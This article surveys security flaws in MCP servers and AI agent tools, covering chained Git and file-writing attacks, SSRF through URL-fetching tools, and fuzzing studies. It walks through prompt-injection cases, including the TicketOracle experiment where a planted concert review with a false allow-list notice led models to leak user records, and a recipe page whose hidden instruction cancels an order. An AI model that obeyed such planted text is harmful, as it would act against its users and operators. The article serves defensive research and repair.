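Cyata first reported the missing path check and `git_init` on 24 June 2025. The report was closed the next day as "informative", a label for reports that need no action. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July that showed overwritten files and code execution. Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted it in September. The Hacker News (2026) covered the flaws in January 2026, after all three had been fixed. It lists the option flaw at 8.1 out of 10 on the older severity scale and 6.4 on the newer one.

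The first two versions in this table repaired those three flaws, and the last two repaired others:

| Version | Repair |
|---|---|
| 2025.9.25 | Removes `git_init` |
| 2025.12.18 | Checks the repository path; rejects options in `git_diff` and `git_checkout` |
| 2026.1.14 | Keeps `git_add` from taking in files outside the repository |
| 2026.10.28 | Stops a nested `.git` file from leading to another repository |

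Cyata tells users to install version 2025.12.18 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists the fixed version as 2025.12.17, but that record went online before the fixed version came out.

The new path check works much like the one in `read_manual`. According to GitLab, the server resolves the configured repository and the requested path, following links, and confirms that the path is inside the repository. The maintainers removed `git_init` because they decided that the server should only work with existing repositories, so that tool needed no check.

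The December version checked `repo_path`, but `git_add` also takes a list of file paths to include in the next commit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that paths containing `../` could add files from outside the repository. A later commit and push might then publish them. The Python library behind the tool did not enforce the repository boundary, so the maintainers switched to Git's own command, which does. A developer who fixes one path argument should look for others in the same tool call.

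The October 2026 flaw involved a pointer that resolving links does not reveal. `.git` is normally a folder, but it can also be a small text file that gives the location of the repository's data. Git uses such files for projects nested inside other projects. rulestack (2026), in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its ...*, reports that a folder with such a file could let tool calls read and change a repository outside the permitted one. The operating system treats the file as ordinary text and only Git treats it as a pointer, so a function like `resolve()` has no link to follow. The check would have to get from Git the location of the repository it was about to use, then test that location.

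rulestack also points out that the configuration in the project's README starts the server without naming a version, so users should find out which one they are running. A related advisory covers the Filesystem server, where the flaw was a regression, meaning that a later change broke something that had worked before. For these two servers, a fix from 2025 is not enough.

### Two tools that are unsafe together

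Cyata's code execution attack required both the Git server and a tool that writes files, such as the Filesystem server or the file editor built into many coding assistants.

Cyata's attack relies on a repository's settings file, which can name commands for Git to run while it processes the project's files. The Git server creates a repository in a folder where the assistant may write, and the file-writing tool adds the attacker's command to the settings file. An ordinary request to add a file to the next commit then makes Git run the command. Cyata had first tried Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but a hook must be marked as executable and the file-writing tools could not do that.

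This attack works even if both tools stay inside their permitted folders. The Filesystem server writes text files in a project and the Git server adds files to a commit, as they were designed to do, but Git treats one of those text files as a list of commands to run. A user who gives an assistant both tools has in effect given it a way to run programs, even if neither tool's description mentions this.

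The removal of `git_init` blocks the attack as Cyata carried it out. But a coding assistant usually works in a folder that is already a repository, so its file-writing tool should also stay out of Git's own files. With a path that the tool has already resolved and checked, this takes a few more lines:

```python
parts = path.relative_to(PROJECT).parts
if ".git" in (part.lower() for part in parts):
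    raise ValueError("Git's own files are off limits")
```

The comparison ignores case because macOS and Windows usually treat `.GIT` and `.git` as the same folder. Cyata notes that some of the routes it used are now more restricted. It advises users to review which MCP servers they run together and to watch for unexpected `.git` folders.

An attacker can exploit Git's settings without influencing the model. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security found in seven command-line coding agents. These agents run Git when they start, to find out which branch they are on and what has changed. If the project's Git settings file names a command, Git runs it before the user has asked for anything. This isn't a chained attack, because nobody has to influence a tool call, but it shows how much an attacker gains from being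 able to write that one file. Heaton warns particularly about projects that arrive as a zip file or a shared folder. A zip file can include the settings file, which Git doesn't copy when it downloads a repository in the normal way.

Reviewing tools one by one will miss problems like these. For every tool that can write something, a developer needs to know which other tools will later act on what it wrote. Build scripts and editor settings need the same review as Git's files, since other programs run commands from them too.

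Restricting only one of the tools may not be enough either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs shell commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can reach, but its file-editing tools run outside the sandbox. rulestack (2026), in *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox ...*, reports that sandboxed code could make the editing tool change a file outside the project folder, which the code could not have reached directly. Users on macOS need version 2.1.251 or later.

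## Server-side request forgery: the TicketOracle experiment and repaired MCP servers

A file tool can open only what its own computer can read. The shop's `fetch_page` can also contact other computers. The careless version is one line long:

```python
def fetch_page(url):
    return requests.get(url, timeout=5).text
```

The function downloads a recipe from a link the customer pastes, and it would download a page from the shop's stockroom system in the same way.

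### Addresses that only the server can reach

The shop's network blocks connections from outside, so nobody can open the stockroom system from home. Developers of internal software often rely on that block instead of requiring a password, so nothing stops a request from the shop's own server.

Some programs accept connections only from the computer they run on. They listen on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Other machines on the same network can't open an administration page served this way, but `fetch_page` can if it runs on the same server as the page.

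On a cloud server, a more valuable target is the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from the server itself. Programs on the server can get temporary keys from it for the company's other cloud services, such as file storage. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes how a caller could use auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that fetches web pages, to request these keys and receive them in the tool's response. The attacker could then try them from another computer. Some metadata services answer only requests that carry a special header, which stops a tool that can't add one.

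The security company Bishop Fox warns in *Otto Support* that a single mishandled URL in an MCP server can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account. The case studies in *Otto Support* include Microsoft's document converter MarkItDown.

### A concert chatbot with one tool

An attacker who works through a chatbot still has to get the model to pass on the address. To measure how often different models would do so, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small web application with a database of concerts, ticket prices and reviews, and a chatbot that answers questions about them. The chatbot has one tool, `fetch_event_data`, which takes a URL, sends it a GET request (the type a browser sends to load a page) and returns the response, cut to a fixed length. Despite its name, the tool accepts any URL.

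The same machine runs an administration program that listens only on the loopback address. The program holds users' postal addresses and phone numbers, and it can create or delete users and events. The attacker can't connect to it, but can type into the chat and post reviews. The researchers assumed that an attacker could guess the program's paths, since developers tend to choose predictable ones such as `/admin/users`.

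They tested five scenarios. In the first four, the attacker types a request into the chat that includes the full URL:

- **Port probing:** the tool contacts a numbered port on the server, and the chatbot's reply reveals whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak:** the tool fetches the list of users.
- **Deletion:** the tool opens an address that deletes something, such as a user, and returns a confirmation.
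- **Blind deletion:** the tool opens a similar address, but the response is empty.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary visitor later asks what people thought of the concert.

The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario on each of seven models in April 2026. A trial usually counted as a success if the model called the tool with the attacker's URL and repeated the result in its reply. For blind deletions, which give the model nothing to repeat, the researchers checked the server's log for the request. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten:

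| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review | Planted review, allow-list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
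| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and every direct attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B. For the models in between, how harmful a request was did not predict whether the attack succeeded. GPT-oss never revealed the list of users but carried out the deletion every time. Gemini 3 Pro refused every port probe, but it leaked user data in seven trials and carried out the deletion in all ten. Testing Gemini only with port probes would have missed both of these failures.

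Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian observe that newer models seem to have stricter safeguards. Their failure to reproduce the older SQL attacks also fits this observation. But Gemini was one of the recent flagship models tested, so a developer can't judge a model's caution by its release date.

The deletions also depended on a mistake outside the chatbot. By convention, a GET request should never change anything, but TicketOracle's administration program deletes records in response to one. If it had required a POST request, which is meant for changes, `fetch_event_data` could not have deleted anything, whichever model wrote the tool call.

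### Ten trials in one conversation

The ten trials of each scenario ran consecutively in one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. A model that has just refused a request is likely to refuse it again. Claude's refusals of the repeated port-probing request shrank from long explanations to little more than single words. Ten identical results may therefore reflect one repeated decision, much like the job board's 20 runs at zero temperature.

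Even ten independent refusals would leave a lot of doubt, because a model that complied a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten times in about one test out of 18.

The scoring could also hide some failures. In the ordinary deletion scenario, a model that deleted a user without mentioning it in the reply would not have counted as a success. This doesn't affect Claude's zeros, because Claude didn't send the request in any trial.

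The researchers deliberately built TicketOracle without URL checks, and their attacker always supplied the exact address. The experiment therefore measures whether a model will forward a suspicious URL. It can't show how many real applications would accept one, or whether a model could find an internal address from a vague request. Newer models have replaced those in the table, so a developer choosing a model now would have to repeat the test.

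### An allow-list that the model has to apply

In a second version of TicketOracle, the researchers added an allow-list of URL patterns and concerts to the prompt and told the model to refuse everything else. All four direct attacks then failed on every model.

The list is text in the prompt that the model has to read and apply, and `fetch_event_data` still accepts any URL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches forbidden URLs before the model's reasoning can act on them, which would be true if the list were in the tool's code.

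The planted review exposed this weakness with a false notice that the administration page was now on the list. Llama fetched the user records in all ten trials, up from six without the list, while successful attacks on GPT-oss fell from five to none.

The researchers conclude that the hardening amplified the attack on Llama. Their results can't show this, because they added a list to the prompt and, at the same time, added text to the review to get around that list. The ten failures with the list in place are still good evidence that a rule in the prompt isn't enough. The direct attacks may have been at a disadvantage, since the researchers did not optimise those prompts against the models.

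The stolen records appear in the ordinary visitor's chat, but the attacker can use the chat too, so they could post the review and then ask about the concert themselves. With Llama, this might give the attacker the data that the allow-list had blocked in a direct request.

### Five repaired MCP servers

Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all repaired the same flaw in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher listed as Syed in his own technical draft, had reported all five cases and announced the repairs together in October 2026.

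The best documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which can also send requests to a web service and lets a caller influence part of the URL path. According to Google's description in *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, a crafted path could change the request's destination outright or trigger an open redirect, a page on some websites that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in the link. The toolbox then sent its request to the new address without checking it.

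Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and listed versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected. The security company IONIX dates the repaired version, 1.5.0, to 18 June 2026, six weeks before the public record appeared. The new version checks IP addresses and lets developers set whether the toolbox may contact private networks.

JPMorgan's server searched documentation and had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against a list of permitted ones, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL, so JPMorgan's changes probably introduced the flaw. Syed rates its severity as medium and reports that JPMorgan's security team confirmed the finding and deployed a fix.

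Weaviate's flaw was in the settings that determine which address its Google module contacts. The company now restricts those settings to Google's API hosts. DINUM's server, which gives AI applications access to France's open-data platform, fetched URLs that others supplied. Syed also reported findings that were still open in five US federal MCP servers, one of which handles claims for Veterans Affairs.

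In May, Syed had predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all make this mistake, and he regards the five repairs as confirmation. The repairs show that very different organisations can make it, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many servers he examined and found sound.

### When the attacker needs a model

Anyone who could connect to Google's toolbox could exploit the flaw without a model by writing the tool call themselves. According to the description, the crafted path can come from an attacker or from a malicious prompt, and the severity rating is for an attack that needs no login and no action by a user. For companies that can't upgrade immediately, IONIX advises blocking direct access to the toolbox from untrusted networks.

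An outside attacker would then have to go through the company's assistant, where a cautious model could hinder the attack, as Claude did in TicketOracle.

Syed's draft cites public bug reports about two more servers, one that fetches web pages and one, from Microsoft, that operates a browser. A browser tool can be more dangerous than a fetching tool because it may run with the user's own profile. An attacker who controls which address it opens might then reach websites where the user is already logged in, as well as internal systems.

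### Building the address in the application

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) attributes such flaws to a lack of binding security requirements in the protocol's specification. The specification's chapter on tools does require servers to validate all inputs, but developers still have to know how to validate a URL.

TicketOracle's tool doesn't need to accept URLs at all, because it only ever has to fetch concert data. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the address itself from a validated identifier, although they did not test this repair. It could look like this:

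```python
def fetch_event_data(event_id):
    if event_id not in EVENTS:
        raise ValueError("no such event")
    reply = requests.get(f"{EVENT_API}/events/{event_id}",
                         allow_redirects=False, timeout=5)
    return reply.text[:MAX_LENGTH]
```

The model now supplies only the name of a concert, and the application decides which server to contact. A planted review can at worst make the chatbot look up a different concert. Without the first check, an identifier could contain slashes and dots that lead to another path on the same server. Turning redirects off prevents the problem found in Google's toolbox, where a request could start at a permitted service and be redirected elsewhere.

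Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend that administration programs require a login instead of relying on their position in the network. An attacker who found another way to send a request would still need a password.

### Checking where a link leads

The shop's `fetch_page` can't use this repair, because customers paste links that the shop has never seen. It has to work out where each link leads, which the link's text doesn't show. The owner of a domain decides which IP address its name resolves to, and can choose 127.0.0.1.

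GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) describes this mistake in mcp-searxng, an MCP server for the search engine SearXNG. Its page-reading tool compared the host name with a list of private names and addresses but never looked up the name's IP address, so a harmless-looking domain that resolved to a private address passed the check.

A tool that looks up a domain name, checks the address, and then passes the URL to an ordinary download function is still vulnerable, because that function looks the name up again. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's domain returns a public address for the check and a private one for the connection. The tool therefore has to connect to the same address it checked. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-73080* (2026), the developers of SeaweedFS, a file storage system, fixed an SSRF flaw this way.

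For the shop, the repaired tool could look like this:

```python
def public_address(host):
    ip = socket.gethostbyname(host)        # the only lookup
    if not ipaddress.ip_address(ip).is_global:
        raise ValueError("not a public address")
    return ip

def fetch_page(url):
    for _ in range(4):                     # one page, up to three redirects
        link = urllib3.util.parse_url(url)
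        if link.scheme != "https" or link.port not in (None, 443):
            raise ValueError("not an ordinary web link")
        pool = urllib3.HTTPSConnectionPool(
            public_address(link.host), server_hostname=link.host)
        page = pool.request("GET", link.request_uri,
                            headers={"Host": link.host},
                            redirect=False, timeout=5)
        target = page.get_redirect_location()
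        if not target:
            return page.data.decode(errors="replace")
        url = urljoin(url, target)
    raise ValueError("too many redirects")
```

`public_address` looks up the name once and rejects loopback addresses, private addresses and the metadata service's address. If the address passes, the tool connects to it. The tool uses the original name only to tell the website which page the customer wants and to check the site's security certificate. Requiring HTTPS also makes rebinding harder, because an internal system would need a valid certificate for the attacker's domain.

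`redirect=False` stops the library from following redirects automatically. The loop runs the same checks on each new link as on the first. Syed writes in his draft that servers should not follow redirects by default, and that those that do must validate every destination. An internal system with a public IP address would still pass these checks, so a network rule is worth having as well.

### Repairs that missed an address

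`gethostbyname` returns only IPv4 addresses, the kind with four numbers, so the shop's tool can't open sites that use only the newer IPv6 system. But this avoids a common source of mistakes, because IPv6 has several ways to write an address that contains an IPv4 address, and a filter has to recognise all of them.

According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857*, the filter in auth-fetch-mcp missed the loopback address when its last part was written as `7f00:1`, which is 127.0.0.1 in hexadecimal. Version 3.0.2 converts such addresses to the ordinary form before checking them.

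The MCP Registry, a directory of MCP servers, had a similar flaw despite a sounder design. To confirm that a publisher owns a domain, it fetches a key file from that domain. It refused private addresses at connection time, as Syed recommends. But GitLab's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) reports that the registry's block-list relied mainly on the programming language's built-in address categories, which left out some IPv6 ranges. An attacker could exploit this gap without an account or a model.

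Lists of forbidden names have the same weakness. The CKAN MCP Server, which searches open-data portals, let the caller supply a portal's address. OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) recorded a possible way around an earlier attempted repair. The old check looked for the name `localhost`, and version 0.4.106 added `ip6-localhost` and `ip6-loopback`. No list can include every name that an attacker might register, so the server also has to check the IP address that the name resolves to.

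The developer of mcp-fetch-server has had to repair its address checks twice within a year. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions <1.1.0* (2025) describes a function that was meant to block private addresses but did not, and advises users to install version 1.1.0. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another SSRF flaw in version 1.1.0, in the functions that validate the URL and the address it resolves to. The flaw is rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and OffSeq knows of no exploitation. Users need version 1.2.0 to fix it.

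Developers can catch some of these mistakes by testing a running server. Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, sends three requests: one to a harmless outside page, one to an outside page that redirects to a forbidden address, and one directly to the metadata service. It reports a flaw if the server reaches a forbidden destination. When he wrote the draft, Syed had tried it only on servers built for testing. These requests would not have exposed the flaw in mcp-searxng, so it would help to add a fourth, to a domain name that resolves to a private address.

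## How often these flaws turn up in agent software

The earlier cases include only servers in which someone had found a flaw, so they can't show how common such flaws are. To find that out, researchers have to choose a group of programs first and then test them all. Several teams have done this since 2024, with results ranging from fewer than three flaws per thousand code repositories to flaws in 43% of servers. Much of the difference comes from how they chose the programs and what they counted as a flaw.

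### Following text through the source code

An early search used LLMSmith, a tool presented at a security conference in 2024, to look for ways to run an attacker's code on an application's server. As Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe it, LLMSmith traced paths from user input, through the model, to functions that execute code, and then tried to exploit those paths with prompts. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received numbers in the public catalogue.

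It is hard to trace paths through this kind of software without running it. An application like the shop's picks each tool by the name in the model's reply, so the source code alone doesn't show which function will run. LLMSmith approximated these connections by matching names. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later ran LLMSmith on 20 agents and got 10 real vulnerabilities and 332 false alarms. In many of the false alarms, the user had no control over the value that reached the dangerous function, or the developer had already restricted it. LLMSmith also missed 25 known flaws, 16 of them because it covered only three functions.

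### Writing a prompt for a chosen function

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, which tests an agent while it is running. It starts from a dangerous function, such as one that executes SQL, and works backwards through the code that calls it. The class and function names in that code usually describe what a feature does, so a language model uses them to write an ordinary request for that feature. For the shop's `look_up_order`, the request might be a question about where a parcel is.

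AgentFuzz sends the request to the agent and records which functions run. If the agent picks the wrong tool, AgentFuzz rewords the request to describe the right one. If the right tool stops at a condition in the code, such as a requirement that the argument contain a certain word, AgentFuzz works out a value that meets it. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test value and checks whether that value reaches the function too.

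The 20 agents were open-source projects with a web interface and more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. They contained 828 calls to dangerous functions. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the agents, including AutoGPT and Langflow, and 23 had CVE numbers when the study came out. Liu and colleagues then replaced the test values with harmful ones by hand and confirmed that all 34 flaws were exploitable.

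The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Fourteen of the attacks needed extra wording to get past the model's caution or the developer's instructions. The other 20 didn't, including all the SSRF and SQL injection attacks. A link in a request to fetch a page probably looked too ordinary to trigger a refusal. A more cautious model might stop some of the 14, but it may not stop attacks that look like normal use.

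The team reviewed 83 of the calls AgentFuzz had not reported to see what it had missed. In 78 of them, a user could not control the value. Four had adequate checks and one was vulnerable. At that rate, about ten more flaws would remain among the unreported calls, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate. AgentFuzz missed the flaw because it tests one message at a time, and the agent stored the attacker's text and used it only in response to a second message.

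### Nearly 40,000 repositories

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, applied a similar method to 39,884 repositories of MCP servers found through a keyword search of GitHub. Their program first looks for paths from a tool's arguments to a shell, a network request or a file. It then connects a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to the server and revises a prompt until the attacker's value has a visible effect. The team counted a flaw only after observing that effect. They found 106 new flaws, 67 of which had catalogue numbers by the time of the study.

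The model sometimes interfered with the attack. In one published example, it escaped the quotation marks and semicolons in the attacker's value, which made the value harmless, and the program needed eight rounds to get a working version through. A developer who tried one prompt and saw the model neutralize the value might wrongly conclude that the tool was safe.

Sun and colleagues report that their program missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers in a test set (10 of 130). But 67 of those servers were in the set because the program had found them. The ten misses involved types of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so they must all be among the other 63. The program therefore missed about 16% of the servers that other people had found to be vulnerable.

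The number of catalogue entries is a poor measure of how common flaws are because it depends heavily on how hard researchers have been looking. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 entries, removed those unrelated to the protocol, and had 24 left in February 2026. Most were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Sun and colleagues' single search produced 67 entries, nearly three times as many.

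### Testing tools without a model

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) is a fuzzer, a program that runs other software repeatedly with varied inputs. It leaves the model out of the attack and calls each tool directly with hostile arguments. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, which would miss most of the flaws in this field, since a file tool that opens the wrong file may return its contents normally.

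ToFu instead infers correct behaviour from the tool's description. If an argument is supposed to be a file inside a workspace, ToFu checks whether the tool opens any file outside that workspace. A language model selects which of 74 checks suit the tool and writes the first test inputs. Fixed code then determines whether the tool has failed. ToFu tested most tools for 60 seconds each.

The first results contained 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates. This left 253 verified flaws, affecting 343 tools in 118 servers. There are more affected tools than flaws because several tools may share the same faulty code.

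The table compares these flaws with the 34 that AgentFuzz found:

| Flaw class | Liu and colleagues, 20 agents | Ananto and colleagues, 273 MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Not tested | 115 |
| Path traversal | Not tested | 64 |
| Log injection | Not tested | 58 |
| SSRF | 10 | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Not tested | 5 |
| Command injection | 5 | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | Not tested | 1 |
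| Code injection | 13 | 0 |
| SQL injection | 4 | 0 |
| Template injection | 2 | 0 |

In code injection, the application runs an attacker's text as part of its own program, and in template injection it treats the text as instructions for building a page. In reflected output, a tool returns part of its input without neutralising any HTML in it, which is dangerous if a browser displays the result as a web page. Log injection uses line breaks in an argument to create false log entries, which could mislead someone investigating an attack.

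Of the 253 vulnerabilities that researchers found in MCP servers, 173 are reflected output or log injection. Path traversal, SSRF and command injection account for 74, or 29%, so the number of ways to steal files or run commands is much smaller than the total.

Some of the flaws were still serious. One tool for taking screenshots of web pages also accepted the address of a local file and returned a picture of its contents. During the tests, another server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine.

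### What 43% is a percentage of

The 118 flawed servers are 43% of the 273 in the main sample, but those 273 were selected in several rounds. Ananto and colleagues began with a public collection of 13,875 records. They kept projects with at least ten stars, written in Python or JavaScript, that offered at least one tool. This left 1,404. They could install and start 482 of these, and ToFu ran at least one tool call on 417.

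A server counted among the 273 only if it also had at least one tool that returned a successful result for a hostile input. This rule removed servers that couldn't work without a password or an outside service, but it would also have removed any server that correctly rejected everything ToFu sent. The share with a verified flaw falls to 28% when measured against the 417. That figure may be too low, because ToFu could hardly test a server that refused every call for lack of a password.

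The same problem probably explains why the table shows no SQL injection. About a fifth of the Python projects contained code that executes SQL, but a tool that can't connect to its database fails before it runs a query. The zero is therefore weak evidence that database servers are safe from SQL injection.

Even the list of flaws is only a sample. Three repeat runs each produced between 427 and 436 unreviewed reports, but only 342 reports appeared in all three.

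Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on the 273 servers, which gives a rare comparison between flaws in the code and flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. VIPER-MCP confirmed an attack on 11 servers, but four of these had tools meant to run any code they received, which ToFu doesn't count as a flaw. Both programs found flaws in the other seven, against 118 for ToFu alone.

Part of this gap exists because VIPER-MCP doesn't look for reflected output or log injection. The model also accounts for part of it. On one server with an SSRF flaw, the model called the right tool but gave it an ordinary public address, so nothing harmful happened. However, VIPER-MCP's choices vary from run to run, and it had only ten rounds per attempt, while a real attacker could keep trying for longer.

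These differences also explain most of the gap between 43% and the 106 flaws in nearly 40,000 repositories. Sun and colleagues counted only complete attacks through a model, in three classes of flaw, and divided by the total number of repositories in their collection, including unused ones. Ananto and colleagues counted more kinds of flaw in a much smaller group of working, fairly popular servers. Neither figure is the chance that a particular company's assistant is vulnerable.

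### Database servers

Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, focused on how MCP servers communicate with the systems behind them. Its researchers used an AI-assisted tool to examine about 300 official servers and described flaws in three of them, the servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS database service.

The Doris server checked the SQL query it received but not the name of the database, which it placed in front of the query. This invented function has the same mistake:

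```python
def exec_query(sql, db_name):
    check_query(sql)
    return db.execute(f"USE {db_name}; {sql}")
```

An attacker could put a whole SQL command in `db_name`, where the check would not see it. As with the table name in Anthropic's SQLite server, a placeholder can't stand for a database name, so the repair is to compare it with a list:

```python
def exec_query(sql, db_name):
    if db_name not in DATABASES:
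        raise ValueError("unknown database")
    check_query(sql)
    return db.execute(f"USE {db_name}; {sql}")
```

The Doris server's own check also examined only the first part of the query, so it needed a second fix. Akamai lists versions 0.6 and earlier as affected. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025.

StarTree's server for Pinot accepted queries over the network without requiring a login. It checked only that the SQL began with `SELECT`, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. Akamai calls this SQL injection, though the tool was built to accept complete queries, much like Anthropic's Postgres server. The missing login was the more serious mistake, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

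StarTree added a login option in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai reported the problem. Akamai says the weak SQL check is still in the code. Users should turn on the login and connect the server through a database account that can read only the tables the assistant needs.

The Alibaba server has a tool that describes the structure of a database to anyone who can connect, again without a login. It reveals table names and similar details, not customer records, but those details would help an attacker write a harmful query. Every version is affected and Alibaba decided not to fix it, so anyone who runs the server has to block outside access to it at the network level.

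The three servers out of 300 don't establish a 1% rate of flaws, because Akamai calls them "representative samples of a broader problem" and doesn't say how many others it checked closely or found to be sound. The 15,000 stars listed for Doris and 6,000 for Pinot may overstate the popularity of their MCP servers. The stars appear to belong to the databases themselves, and many database users have probably never installed the MCP server.

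### Servers on the public internet

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers that were online in July 2026, while the other searches examined code or copies of servers on the researchers' own machines. Padilla, an independent researcher, searched 11 sources, including package registries and website certificate records, and confirmed 640 working MCP servers. He ran his own testing program on 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities, among them SQL injection, SSRF and path traversal. By the time of the study, 19 of the reports were public.

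Padilla tested only with direct requests and excluded attacks that go through a model. Some of the evidence is indirect because he avoided taking real data. In one SSRF case, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond when he gave it the address of the cloud metadata service, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. This suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained the keys.

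In Padilla's third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. This is a better measure of open access than his finding that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a common standard for granting access, because many of those servers could still have required a password or a key.

The total number of vulnerable servers is harder to estimate. Padilla cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP servers reachable from the internet in May 2026, but his 640 are not a random sample of them. Many servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 in the third scan, 193 did not respond three days later. The count also leaves out servers that run on a developer's own computer, where an attacker most needs the model to reach the flaw.

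### Evidence of real attacks

None of these studies reports a criminal using a chained attack against a victim. They show that a flaw exists, and in Liu's and Sun's studies, researchers also led a model to trigger it.

When the US agency CISA reviewed the aws-mcp-server flaw in 2025, it knew of no exploitation. Pedro and colleagues acknowledged that reports of real prompt-to-SQL attacks are rare. Attackers have exploited a flaw in Langflow, but they sent their requests straight to the server, not through a model.

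The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks are not happening. If investigators find the damage, they may record it as an ordinary SQL injection or a stolen key, because the database receives only a query from the application's usual account. To trace the damage to the model, they would need a log that links each tool call to the conversation or document that prompted it.

Attackers may also have easier options for now. Nearly a quarter of the servers in one scan were open to anyone, so it often makes more sense to call a tool directly than to spend eight rounds persuading a model to do it. As companies add logins to their servers or move them inside private networks, the assistant may become one of the few ways left to reach them.

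## How these chains differ from attacks on the model alone

An attacker may reach the same faulty line of code by calling an open server directly or by working through an assistant, and repairing that line stops both attacks. But a deceived model can also do damage through tools that have no faulty code. The term "prompt injection" covers deceiving the model in either case, although a programmer can permanently fix only the faulty code.

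### Four attacks on the shop

In a jailbreak, a visitor persuades the shop's assistant to write something its training or instructions forbid, such as insults about a rival shop. This is a model-only attack because it affects only what the model writes. The text can still hurt someone, for example by giving dangerous advice, but the attack doesn't change any orders or extract files from the server.

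Now suppose the shop adds a tool for cancelling orders:

```python
def cancel_order(order_id, customer_id):   # customer_id comes from the login session
    db.execute(
        "UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' "
        "WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (order_id, customer_id))
```

The `cancel_order` function uses a parameterised query and can cancel only the logged-in customer's own orders. A customer mentions order K-20417, for a mixer, and pastes a link to a recipe, asking whether the mixer can handle it. Someone has planted an instruction on the recipe page to cancel the order, and the model follows it by calling `cancel_order`. The customer loses the order even though all the tool code works as its developers intended.

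In a chained attack, the tool does something its developers never intended. The carelessly written `read_manual` opens the payment settings when the model passes it `../config/payments.ini`. If the shop had also exposed the program behind that tool to the internet, an attacker could send it the same path without a model.

| | Jailbreak | Misuse of a working tool | Chained attack | Direct attack on the service |
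|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | The model's training or instructions | The model follows the attacker's text, and the application lets it act on it | The tool's code | The service's code or its login |
| Whose authority the attacker uses | Nobody's | The user's or the application's | The application's | The service's |
| Possible harm | Forbidden or confidential text | Anything the tool is meant to do | Anything the tool's process or account can do | Anything the service's process or account can do |
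| Does a code fix remove it? | No, but training and filters make it rarer | Not while the tool keeps its purpose, but limits reduce the harm | Yes | Yes |
| How to test for it | Try many prompts and count the failures | Plant text in realistic tasks and read the tool-call log | Call the tool with hostile arguments, then try to reach it through the model | Send hostile requests to the service |

After an incident, a developer can often tell whether the cause was a flaw in a tool or an attack on the model alone by repeating the logged tool call by hand on a test copy of the system. If `read_manual` opens the payment settings, its code is faulty. If `cancel_order` cancels the customer's order, the tool worked as intended, and the developer must find out why the model was allowed to call it. The developer should then send the same request from outside the network, because if it works there too,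 the attacker didn't need the assistant.

Some attacks fit more than one column. In Trend Micro's support-desk example, SQL injection planted the prompt that later misused a working e-mail tool.

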